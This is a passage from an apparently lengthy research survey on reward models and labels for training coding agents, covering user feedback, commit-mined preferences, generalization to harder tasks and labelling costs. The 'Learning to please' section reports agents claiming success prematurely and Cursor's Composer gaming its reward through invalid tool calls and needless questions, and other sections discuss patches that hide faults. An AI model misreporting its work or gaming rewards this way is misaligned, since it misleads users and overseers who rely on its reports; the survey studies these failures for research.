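Another of their experiments gives the Qwen Team's objection some support. They fine-tuned a coding model on equally large sets of segments chosen in different ways:

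| Training segments | SWE-bench Verified (% resolved) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.6 |
| Random | 46.2 |
| Highest-scoring according to the critic | 47.8 |
| All code survived | 50.4 |

Recorded outcomes were more useful than the critic's predictions of them, although the difference was only 13 tasks out of 500. However, the critic can also score the 96% of segments that have no survival label.

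Everyday chat provides a more favourable example. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. It matched or beat conventional reward models, was better calibrated, and improved a policy trained with it. So reward models can learn from user feedback, but improvement during one training run doesn't show how long a fixed reward model would remain reliable.

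A reward model loses information when it no longer has the user's reply. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to difficult questions and had language models revise them. The small model Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% of the errors with simulated user feedback and 42.7% without it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without. For the errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only with feedback, they showed both revisions to a stronger model, which picked the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. A reward model that scores the answer alone could miss the same errors.

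This may help explain earlier disappointing results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on user feedback improved results on one chat benchmark but not on a harder one, and called the signal noisy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automatic judges miss some of the improvement.

They also found noise that better judges wouldn't remove. A filter marked only 47.9% of real feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't a bad answer. Likewise, a developer who adds a requirement after seeing a patch hasn't shown that the patch was wrong.

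### Preferences from code commits

Version histories contain judgements made long before anyone used a coding assistant. A commit is a saved change to a project, so it supplies two versions of the same code, and the later version is presumably the one the developers preferred. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, turned commits into training pairs for reward models as follows:

1. Find commits on GitHub that change a single file in an openly licensed project.
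2. Use search terms and trained classifiers to pick out changes that seem to improve one of five qualities: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security.
3. Keep commits that belong to merged pull requests in established projects and that nobody has reverted. An established project has at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues.
4. Have several language models check that each change has a single clear purpose, and drop it if they don't agree.
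5. Have a language model write a request that the change would answer.

The fourth step matters because if a commit fixes a bug and also renames variables, it's unclear which quality improved. The full training set has more than 350,000 pairs, drawn from commits, coding contest programs, and programs written by language models, some with deliberately inserted bugs.

About 65% of the training examples came with an instruction naming one quality to judge, 20% had an instruction listing all five, and 15% had no instruction. The same reward model can therefore score a patch for security alone or for readability alone. Training used the pairwise loss with two additions, one that keeps scores from growing too large and one that has the model continue to predict the text of the preferred code.

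The difference from test-based training is largest for qualities that tests don't measure. On Paul and colleagues' benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Themis model picked the more secure code in 93.3% of pairs, compared with 73.3% for the CodeScaler model of the same size, which learned from test results. On correctness, the scores were closer, at 91.8% and 87.4%. But more than three-quarters of the benchmark's security pairs came from the same mining process as Themis's training commits. Those commits came from different projects and earlier dates, which rules out simple memorisation, but Themis could still have learned quirks of the process.

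Commits also pair new code with the code it replaced, and seldom with another solution to the same problem. SymPy's history could supply a pair in which the developers' fix is preferred to the buggy code, but not one in which it is preferred to CodeStory's patch, because the project never merged that patch. If the project had merged it, the mining process could have recorded the patch as an improvement until someone noticed the fault. A merge is one maintainer's decision, and other maintainers might have rejected the change.

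GitHub found another limitation of code histories when it trained an early version of its edit-suggestion model on internal pull requests. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than an untuned language model. Pull requests show the finished change, but not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts, or when the right choice was to leave the code alone. GitHub had to record volunteers' editing sessions instead. Commit histories are therefore better suited to judging finished code than each step an agent takes.

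### Faults that users don't notice

Users can react only to what they have noticed so far. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. When an agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of what it produced was committed, compared with 55.9% when the developer and the agent both contributed. Yet an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second.

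Developers kept more of the agent's code in the sessions where that code was less secure. Some may have inspected it less closely, though the two groups may also have worked on different tasks. Either way, a reward model that treated kept code as good code could learn to favour less secure code.

A developer could catch more faults by waiting several months to label a patch, so that bug reports and later corrections have time to appear. But by then users may have stopped using the model that wrote the patch, and Cursor's training depends on reactions to the current model.

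Reactions also depend on the user's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for intermediate and expert users, according to Digital Applied (2026). If a developer counts abandoned sessions as failures, the same work by the agent can be labelled differently for novices and experts.

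The Qwen Team reduced this problem by using only senior engineers, whose complaints are probably better informed than most. But a model trained on their reactions may learn less about what beginners need. Peng and colleagues found that feedback from more users produced stronger reward models, which is a reason to collect feedback from a wide range of people and record their level of experience where possible.

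### Learning to please

An agent can get a better reaction by improving its work or by making the work look better. In Tang and colleagues' data, 22.6% of the complaints involved an agent misreporting its own work, for example by claiming success too early, and these are just the cases that developers caught. A developer who believes a false report will probably move on to the next request, so a labeller would record a neutral or even positive reaction. Training on such labels could teach an agent to write more convincing reports.

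Cursor has seen its models exploit user-based rewards in other ways. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Cursor's coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a controlled comparison, edits by the updated agent stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

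At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating the invalid calls as negative examples. Later, Composer began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

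In both cases, the weakness was in the rules that turned users' behaviour into a reward, so avoiding a learned reward model doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploitation harder, because people trying to finish their work will object. That argument holds for needless questions, which annoy them, but not for a patch like CodeStory's, which makes the error message disappear and gives the user no reason to complain.

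## Which signals carry over to harder or different tasks?

A reward model is most useful on work that nobody has labelled, so its labels usually come from somewhat different work. SWE-RM's training data, for example, left out the tasks that no agent had solved. New work can differ from the labelled work in several ways:

- The tasks may be harder, for example changes across several files instead of one-line fixes.
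- They may involve another programming language or field, or the developer may care about another quality, such as security instead of correctness.
- A different policy may produce the outputs, with its own habits and typical mistakes.
- The policy may have trained against the reward model, so that its outputs contain whatever the reward model overrates.

Success with one kind of change is poor evidence about the others. Most of the studies below test only one or two of them.

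### From easy tasks to hard ones

The most optimistic results come from question answering. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions, tested them on hard ones and calculated

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the gain from training on hard questions a model can get by training on easy ones instead. If a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy questions recover 80% of the gain. Across four sets of science, trivia and mathematics questions, Llama 2 70B usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gain, sometimes from as few as ten examples in its prompt. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already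 has, rather than teaching it new skills.

The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, the share was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Some test questions may have been in Llama 2's training data, so the model could have memorized a few of the answers.

These models answered questions and did not score other models' answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested reward models directly in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Using MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, they trained both the policy and a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, on levels 1 to 3. In some runs they then trained the policy on all five levels, with only the reward model to score its answers to problems from levels 4 and 5.

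| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Levels 1–3 (% correct) | Levels 4–5 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| PPO on easy problems, final answers only | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Iterative DPO on all problems, with the reward model | 49.6 | 10.7 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and DPO trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers. The gain in accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0% is about three more problems solved out of 262. Iterative DPO also reached 16.0% when it used only easy problems, but scored lower when it also used hard ones. With a different training set, in which people had labelled each step, PPO raised accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%.

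The reward models were more useful for choosing among finished answers. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model only on introductory programming problems, then used it to choose among a 34-billion-parameter policy's answers to harder ones. On interview-level problems, a single attempt by the policy passed every test 3.3% of the time, while the attempt the reward model chose from 16 did so 10.7% of the time. On the hardest problems, the pass rate rose from 0 to 3 out of 100. So labels on easy problems can help with moderately harder ones, but we can't conclude much about the hardest level from this experiment.

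Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested reward models on 69 changes between training and test data, including changes of difficulty and field. They picked out 15 varied changes that ordinary fine-tuning handled badly. These include going from easy to hard code, from easy to hard general instructions, and from comparing bad answers with worse ones to comparing two better answers. A reward model has to make this last change whenever its policy improves.

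All three studies used models that are now several generations old, so their exact percentages are mostly of historical interest. Reward models still struggled with fine distinctions in 2026. Paul and colleagues, who built Themis from code commits, tested dozens of reward models on a small set of programs that pass most but not all of their tests. Only the larger Themis models and a handful of others could reliably distinguish degrees of partial correctness.

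### Noisy labels on the hard tasks themselves

A developer could instead collect labels on the hard tasks and accept that many will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, simulated this with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. This changes the quality of the labels and leaves the difficulty of the tasks alone. The measure is

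share of gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

where the student is the larger model and the ceiling is the accuracy it reaches with correct labels. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a labeller at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra term in the loss, which rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, raised this to nearly 80%.

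Students did much worse at reward modelling. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment raised recovery to 30–40%, but Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to find that moment.

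The students had partly learned to copy the labeller's mistakes. When the labeller was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Errors that were harder to imitate did less harm, which fits the earlier distinction between random noise and systematic error. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support by showing that the student's errors depend on how well the labeller generalises and how well calibrated it is, and that too much training on weak labels increases those errors.

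The corrected reading experiment described earlier was more encouraging, since a policy became more accurate when trained with a reward model based on ordinary users' votes. However, that experiment measured the policy's accuracy, while Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models. They never trained a policy against those models, so their study can't show how well the models would have worked in training.

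### When easy labels win

Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones when the training labels contained errors. They made errors twice as common in the hard questions' labels as in the easy ones'. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did.

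By the earlier formula for random noise, reaching the same confidence as with error-free labels takes 1.56 times as many labels when 10% are wrong and 2.78 times as many when 20% are. With those error rates for easy and hard labels respectively, hard labels cost about 3.6 times as much as equally informative easy ones if each hard label costs twice as much, as Hase and colleagues assume in another experiment. Easy labels can therefore be the better purchase even if they lose a good deal of their value in transfer to hard tasks. The case for them is stronger still when the errors on hard tasks are systematic.

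The argument fails if the easy examples don't distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. In most simple bugs, a patch that removes the error message also fixes the fault. A reward model trained on such bugs could learn to check only whether the error is gone. It could match every correct label and still choose CodeStory's patch for SymPy. Adding more easy bugs of the same kind would not correct this, but a few labelled examples in which a patch hides a fault would help.

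Clymer and colleagues found this kind of mistake in a reward model trained on ordinary instructions. When requests promised $100 for disobeying, it often preferred the disobedient answer. It also preferred accurate answers when the instructions explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. Across all the tests, it chose the right answer 66% of the time and the more predictable text 70% of the time. Clymer and colleagues doubt that it had learned the exact rule "prefer the more predictable text". They suspect that it had picked up features common in internet text, such as a helpful tone, which usually go with good answers.

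Transfer can also fail because a hard task needs a skill that training on easier tasks never rewarded. *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (2026) describes a policy trained with an automatic checker to plan energy storage. Its skills carried over to a much larger system with different numbers but the same kinds of decisions. It did not learn to hedge against bad forecasts, because the checker had never rewarded hedging. The experiment tested a policy, but a reward model trained on the checker's verdicts would presumably have the same gap.

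Even a reward model that ranks hard attempts well may give misleading scores, because fewer attempts at hard tasks succeed. A passing test means less on a hard task for the same reason. Suppose that half of the attempts on easy tasks succeed, and that a score of 0.8 there means an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1. On hard tasks where only 10% succeed, the same score gives odds of 4 × (1/9), or a 31% chance of success. Best-of-n still works, but a developer who keeps every trajectory that scores about 0.8 will mostly keep failures.

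### Other languages and other qualities

Paul and colleagues trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 pairs each, from different programming languages. The table shows how often each version picked the better program:

| Training pairs (% correct) | Python | JavaScript | Java | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 85.2 | 83.6 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 83.6 |
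| Python only | 86.0 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 69.8 |
| Java only | 81.4 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 80.3 | 79.6 |

Python and JavaScript check types while a program runs, whereas Java, C and C++ check them beforehand. The Python version did nearly as well on JavaScript as on Python but lost 16 points on C++. The Java version lost less. Training on a mix of languages lowered the score by less than one point on Python and on Java, so there is little reason to train on a single language if pairs in others are available. The underlying language model had already been trained on code in all these languages, which probably explains much of the transfer.

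Transfer between qualities was weaker. Here each version learned from pairs about one quality, and guessing would score 50%:

| Training pairs (% correct) | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Speed | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory use | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
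| Security | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
| All five | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

A reward model trained only on correctness, such as one trained on test results, can judge security to some extent but can judge little about speed or readability. Training on the full set also gave better results on every quality than training only on pairs about that quality, although the full set was larger.

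Paul and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that training on correctness transfers better to the other qualities than training on those qualities transfers to correctness. For example, training on speed gave 74.9% on correctness, while training on correctness gave only 58.8% on speed. The correctness pairs may be easier, since many reward models not specially trained on code score around 80% on them.

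Most existing reward models did much worse at judging correctness on pairs from GitHub commits than on pairs from programming contests. Critics trained on benchmarks also did poorly on real coding sessions. Both results suggest caution about applying a reward model trained on self-contained problems to ordinary software work.

### Fields without a checker

Many technical fields lack the easy mechanical checks available in mathematics and code, so a reward model that could learn good judgement from verified mathematics and apply it elsewhere would be useful.

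Some of the training signal from mathematics carries over to code. In Paul and colleagues' tests, AceMath-72B, a reward model for mathematics, picked the correct program in 84.8% of pairs, but it scored between 53% and 62% on the four qualities other than correctness. Paul and colleagues conclude that mathematical training helps only with the correctness of algorithmic code, which resembles mathematics and has its own checker.

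Clymer and colleagues also tested transfer between more distant fields. A reward model trained on Python problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Much of this accuracy may come from the preference for familiar text, since the better answers in such tests also tend to be more predictable. The transfer from mathematics to judging persuasive comments on an internet forum was among the 15 that reward models handled badly. The labels for that task are noisy, because the "better" comment is the one that got more votes. A student who checked a sample agreed with only 61% of the labels.

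General-purpose reward models, which learn largely from preferences between chat answers, also have trouble with specialist material. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) gave nine of these models pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The models picked the correct answer in 63–79% of MATH pairs but only 53–59% of pairs from GPQA, the science questions that stumped non-experts even with web access.

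Special training in checking can even be a disadvantage. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared models that judge whether an answer matches a reference answer. For reinforcement learning on its problems, a general-purpose language model was a better choice than models fine-tuned for this task. All of these models were given the reference answer, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a field without one. There is still little evidence that models trained on verified mathematics would work in fields such as engineering design or medicine.

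### Another policy's outputs

Some reward models score an attempt before the agent has finished it, so that a developer can abandon bad attempts early. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, built such a method, called Contextual Early Reward (CER), and compared it with reward models trained on other policies' outputs. They used two recent policies and simpler agent software than SWE-RM's developers had used. Each method chose one of eight attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified:

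| Method (% of tasks resolved) | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| OpenHands Critic, after 20 to 80 turns | 57.8–60.4 | 63.4–64.6 |
| SWE-RM, complete attempts | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| CER, after 60 turns | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Perfect choice | 76.2 | 78.6 |

OpenHands Critic, which was trained on test results to score unfinished attempts, was hardly better than random choice on these policies. SWE-RM gained about 3 points on each. It had gained more than 10 points on Qwen3-Coder-Flash when it was used with its developers' own software and had 32 attempts to choose from.

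Yao and colleagues suggest that learned critics are sensitive to changes of policy and of scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They point out that SWE-RM trails CER by 6.0 points on Nemotron but only 3.8 on Qwen, which is related to the models that supplied most of SWE-RM's training data. But SWE-RM's gain over random choice is almost the same for both policies (3.0 and 3.1 points), so the gap is wider on Nemotron because CER does better there. SWE-RM's small gains do fit their explanation, but the experiment changed the policy, the scaffold and the number of attempts together, so it can't show which one mattered.

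CER has a language model write a rubric for each group of attempts, using lessons from earlier tasks. It also had an advantage, because those lessons came from the same benchmark and normally from the same policy, though Yao and colleagues left out lessons from the task in question. When they swapped the two policies' lessons on a sample of 100 tasks, Nemotron did 1 to 2 points better with lessons from Qwen, which is too little to rule out chance. Qwen did 5 to 7 points worse with lessons from Nemotron, which suggests that even written advice about how to judge attempts can depend on the policy it came from.

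Fixed rubrics were no more reliable. Yao and colleagues also had a language model judge using features that other researchers had drawn from real sessions between people and coding agents. Its choices resolved 58.4% and 62.0% of tasks, slightly below random choice. Sun and colleagues had more success in mathematics, where a 7-billion-parameter reward model improved the results of a 34-billion-parameter policy. However, both models had learned from the same data, so this was an easy change of policy.

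### Outputs optimised against the scorer

Choosing the best of many attempts is a mild form of optimisation. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a formula for it. If the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected gain = ρ × (gain from a perfect scorer with the same number of attempts)

If a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, picking the highest-scoring attempt gives half the gain that a perfect scorer would, regardless of the number of attempts. With 32 attempts, the gain is about 1.03 standard deviations of quality, which a perfect scorer would achieve with four.

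The formula assumes that the scores stay equally informative at the top of the range, but they often don't. When Frick and colleagues increased the number of candidate programs on short Python problems, many reward models began to choose worse ones. SWE-RM's developers found the same with small training sets. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which policies trained against a fixed reward model kept gaining reward while their true quality peaked and then fell.

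Paul and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that other researchers had altered to mislead judges. Athene-RM-70B, a general-purpose reward model, picked the correct program in 87.7% of ordinary pairs but only 52–54% of the altered ones. On the altered pairs, the largest Themis model scored 81–83% and the smallest 50–53%. Clymer and colleagues had found in 2023 that larger models were no better at avoiding such traps, but the Themis scores suggest that this may not hold for newer reward models with more varied training. However, the alterations were fixed in advance, and training a policy against a reward model can expose weaknesses that they don't cover.

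Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a rubric for each task from past attempts and their test results, then used the rubrics as the only reward for training a smaller policy. The rubrics agreed with the tests on 72.9% of pairs from held-out past attempts, but agreement averaged 60.9% on attempts the policy made during training. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the policy's attempts becoming less like those used to write the rubrics.

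The policy still improved, from resolving 44.5% of tasks to 51.6%. Training on complete attempts and test results reached 49.7%. A scorer can evidently lose much of its accuracy and still be useful for one training run. Each run used only 250 training tasks, which favours a method that can learn from attempts with identical test results.

### Predicting whether a scorer will help

Training a policy with every candidate reward model would be expensive, so developers usually compare the models' accuracy on a fixed set of labelled pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that how well this accuracy predicts the result of training is an open question. Frick and colleagues tested this with their nine reward models. Each reward model chose better and worse answers from 16 candidates for each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's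 choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained models in 12,190 votes.

Only five of the nine reward models produced a policy that scored above the original. The best policy led the original by 38 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of votes. The benchmark's measure of accuracy on human preferences predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

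Accuracy on votes unsurprisingly predicted votes, but a developer who wants working code needs a different outcome measure. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, such as length and formatting, accuracy on preferences became a slightly worse predictor, while accuracy on verified answers predicted as well as before. Their training method gave the policy little chance to exploit the reward model, so the ranking could change under longer reinforcement learning.

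A reward model's score in its worst category generally predicted results after training better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also supports measuring preferences separately. It tests six kinds of preference individually, reports that the scores correlate strongly with results after training, and finds that reward models often struggle to capture several kinds at once.

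*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that pair accuracy is too coarse because it hides which errors a reward model makes. A model can also do well on pairs but badly on longer lists. Athene-RM-70B was 87.7% accurate on pairs, but when Paul and colleagues had it find fully correct programs in lists of 40, it scored only 25–29% for putting them among its top ten. The 8-billion-parameter Themis model scored 95–96%.

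A developer can better predict how well a reward model will carry over by holding back labelled data that resemble the intended use, such as the hardest tasks, one programming language or all the attempts by one policy. There is no ready-made sample of outputs optimised against the reward model, so the developer has to train a small policy against it and check that policy's outputs using a signal the policy was not trained on.

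The table shows the evidence so far on each kind of transfer. "Untested" means none of the studies described here measured that combination separately.

| Source of labels | Harder tasks | Other languages, qualities or fields | Another policy | Optimised outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified outcomes | Useful for choosing contest programs; tiny gain in training on hard mathematics | Mathematics helps with correct code, barely with other qualities | SWE-RM gained about 3 points on two new policies | Some policies improved; one training run collapsed |
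| Expert judgements | Labels on each step of easy mathematics gave a small gain | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Non-expert preferences | Untested | General-purpose reward models were close to guessing on graduate science | Five of nine general-purpose reward models improved a new policy, judged by votes | A reading policy became more accurate; one general-purpose reward model was close to guessing on altered code |
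| User reactions and code histories | Untested | Good between similar languages, weaker between qualities | A rubric drawn from user sessions did no better than random choice | The largest Themis model scored 81–83% on altered code; untested in training |

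## What does a reliable label cost?

Retraining a reward model for harder tasks or a new policy takes new labels, and the cheapest source depends on how many labels a developer needs for each task. Tests have a high fixed cost per task, because someone has to build an environment where the project runs and write or collect the tests. After that, checking another patch takes about a minute of computer time. Expert labels each cost nearly the same, because an engineer who has just judged one SymPy patch may be quicker with the next but still has to read it. Non-expert votes are cheap, but a developer has to screen the voters and usually needs several votes on each pair. User reactions cost little per label, but only a company that already has users can collect them.

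### Building an environment

Automated pipelines like SWE-Universe produce the cheapest environments. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one on about 572,000 pull requests from Python projects. In two weeks on 64 machines, it produced 45,320 working environments for $891,000, or $19.66 each.

Most of these environments did not end up in the training data. Fu and colleagues had the language model GLM-4.7 attempt every task four times and kept only the tasks it solved once or twice, which excluded impossible or overly easy ones. This step cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments. The total cost was roughly $163 per environment kept, eight times the original figure.

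AI labs also buy tasks from outside companies. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people in this business. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. Part of the gap between these prices and $20 is presumably profit, but vendors also often have to write the task and its grader, then revise both repeatedly to prevent reward hacking. A pipeline reuses an existing bug report, fix and tests.

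Costs vary even more for simulated websites, which labs use to train agents that operate a browser. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported a typical price of about $20,000 per site, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product as complex as Slack. In *WebAnything* (2026), AI agents built such sites for an average of $2.63 each in recorded model fees. That figure excludes browser and other system costs, and only 59 of the 85 sites passed the checks.

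Getting existing code to run can cost even less. In *EnvAgent* (2026), one baseline coding agent spent an average of $0.13 per repository and succeeded on 28 of 54. These figures suggest that model fees are becoming a small part of the cost, and that most of the money goes to making sure an environment gives the right labels.

### Paying people

Yasunaga and colleagues offered experts $250 an hour in early 2025 to work on their benchmark of answers about images. Experts in mathematics and college subjects then rejected 40% of the samples they checked, because answers with the right final result had flawed reasoning. If every sample takes equally long to check, these rejections raise the cost of each usable sample by two-thirds.

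Engineers usually earn less than physicists or lawyers. In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for physicists and $400 for civil rights attorneys, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) lists 350 coding openings on December 5, with a median rate of $60 and a typical range of $35 to $140. The site earns referral fees, and advertised rates may differ from what people earn.

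Pay rates may be rising. Fortune (2026) reports that the recruiting company Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour in January, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports an average of $110 for October. A shift towards better-paid specialists could also explain the increase.

An AI lab pays more than the annotator receives. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that 60–70% of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. At that ratio, an engineer who earns $60 an hour costs the lab $86 to $100.

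The time per label matters as much as the hourly rate. For the benchmark in *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), three full-time professionals with at least two years of Python experience judged 946 cases at about one an hour, even with the developers' fix, the logs from running the code and an AI judge's verdict. If one person judged each case, the work took about 946 hours, which would cost $94,600 at $100 an hour. The programmers who checked votes on BigCodeArena took ten minutes or less per comparison, which would cost up to $17 at the same rate, but they only tried the programs out.

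Figures for general labelling work are less reliable. A recruiter's blog post, *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), puts entry-level pay at $15 an hour. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* gives an average of $31 an hour for freelance AI trainers of all kinds. At $15 an hour, a ten-minute vote costs $2.50 before screening and fees.

### When an environment is cheaper

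The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose an environment costs $1,000 to build and each check costs $0.10. The alternative is to pay three engineers $100 an hour to spend half an hour each on every patch, which costs $150 per label. The environment is cheaper once the number of labels n satisfies

1,000 + 0.10n < 150n, or n > 6.67

so the environment is cheaper from the seventh label on that task. The answer changes considerably with the prices:

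| Cost of environment | Alternative for each label | Environment is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Three engineers, $150 | 1st label |
| $1,000 | Three engineers, $150 | 7th label |
| $1,000 | One engineer, $50 | 21st label |
| $1,000 | Nine non-expert votes, $22.50 | 45th label |
| $20,000 | Three engineers, $150 | 134th label |

In reinforcement learning, a policy may attempt each task dozens or hundreds of times, so tests are almost always cheaper than engineers. The costs can be closer when collecting data for a reward model. Xu and colleagues labelled six attempts per task, which would cost $900 with the three engineers and $1,000.60 with the $1,000 environment. Engineers are cheaper when a user reports a new bug and an agent has written only two or three patches for it.

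However, labels from the same environment have the same gaps in coverage, such as the imaginary coordinates that SymPy's tests don't include. For $1,500, a developer could have the three engineers judge one patch from each of ten tasks, or build one environment and run 5,000 checks on a single task. The second option provides 500 times as many labels but covers far fewer kinds of mistakes.

Guan and colleagues found that errors by fixed test scripts often follow patterns. Their annotators examined 371 cases in which a script and an AI judge disagreed about an agent's code, tests or setup. The script was right in only two cases. It was too strict in 36% of the cases and too lenient in 27%, and the evaluation broke down in another 33%. The annotators could see the AI judge's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

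### How many cheap labels equal one good one?

Cheaper labels are often less accurate, and information theory offers a way to compare them. Suppose a label says which of two patches is better, either patch is equally likely to be better, and the label is right with probability p. Then

information in bits = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A label that is always right provides 1 bit of information, and a label no better than a coin toss provides none. A label that is right 90% of the time provides 0.531 bits, and one that is right 70% of the time provides 0.119. In this example, one 90% label therefore provides about as much information as four and a half 70% labels, if their errors are independent. The earlier 1/(1 − 2e)² rule gives a similar ratio of four.

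At the prices above, half an hour of an engineer's time costs $50, while four and a half non-expert votes cost about $11. The figure of four and a half applies to votes on different pairs. Votes on the same pair are partly redundant, so a majority needs nine votes to be right 90% of the time. Nine votes cost $22.50, which is still less than the engineer's $50.

Systematic error reverses this conclusion. Suppose non-experts' 70% accuracy is an average over two kinds of pair. In four out of five pairs, the better patch also looks better, and non-experts are right 80% of the time. In the remaining fifth, the worse patch has a hidden fault, as CodeStory's does, and they are right only 30% of the time.

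| Share of labels that are correct | One vote | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 80% | 98% |
| Pairs with a hidden fault | 30% | 10% |
| All pairs | 70% | 80% |

Collecting nine votes per pair makes labels nearly perfect on ordinary pairs but much less accurate on pairs with hidden faults. Overall accuracy reaches 80% instead of the expected 90%, and about nine-tenths of the remaining errors involve hidden faults. For pairs with hidden faults, one $50 label from an engineer who has read the relevant parts of the library is more useful than any number of non-expert votes.

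### Judging patches without an environment

A language model can also read the code around a patch. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, built a verifier that searches the repository for evidence instead of running tests. Its input is the issue, the candidate patch and a reference patch, which is the developers' own fix. It works as follows:

1. The model writes two to four questions about the issue, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it might break.
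2. For each question, a separate agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns an answer with the relevant code.
3. The model reads the answers and both patches, then outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The probabilities of the two answers give a score, as in SWE-RM.

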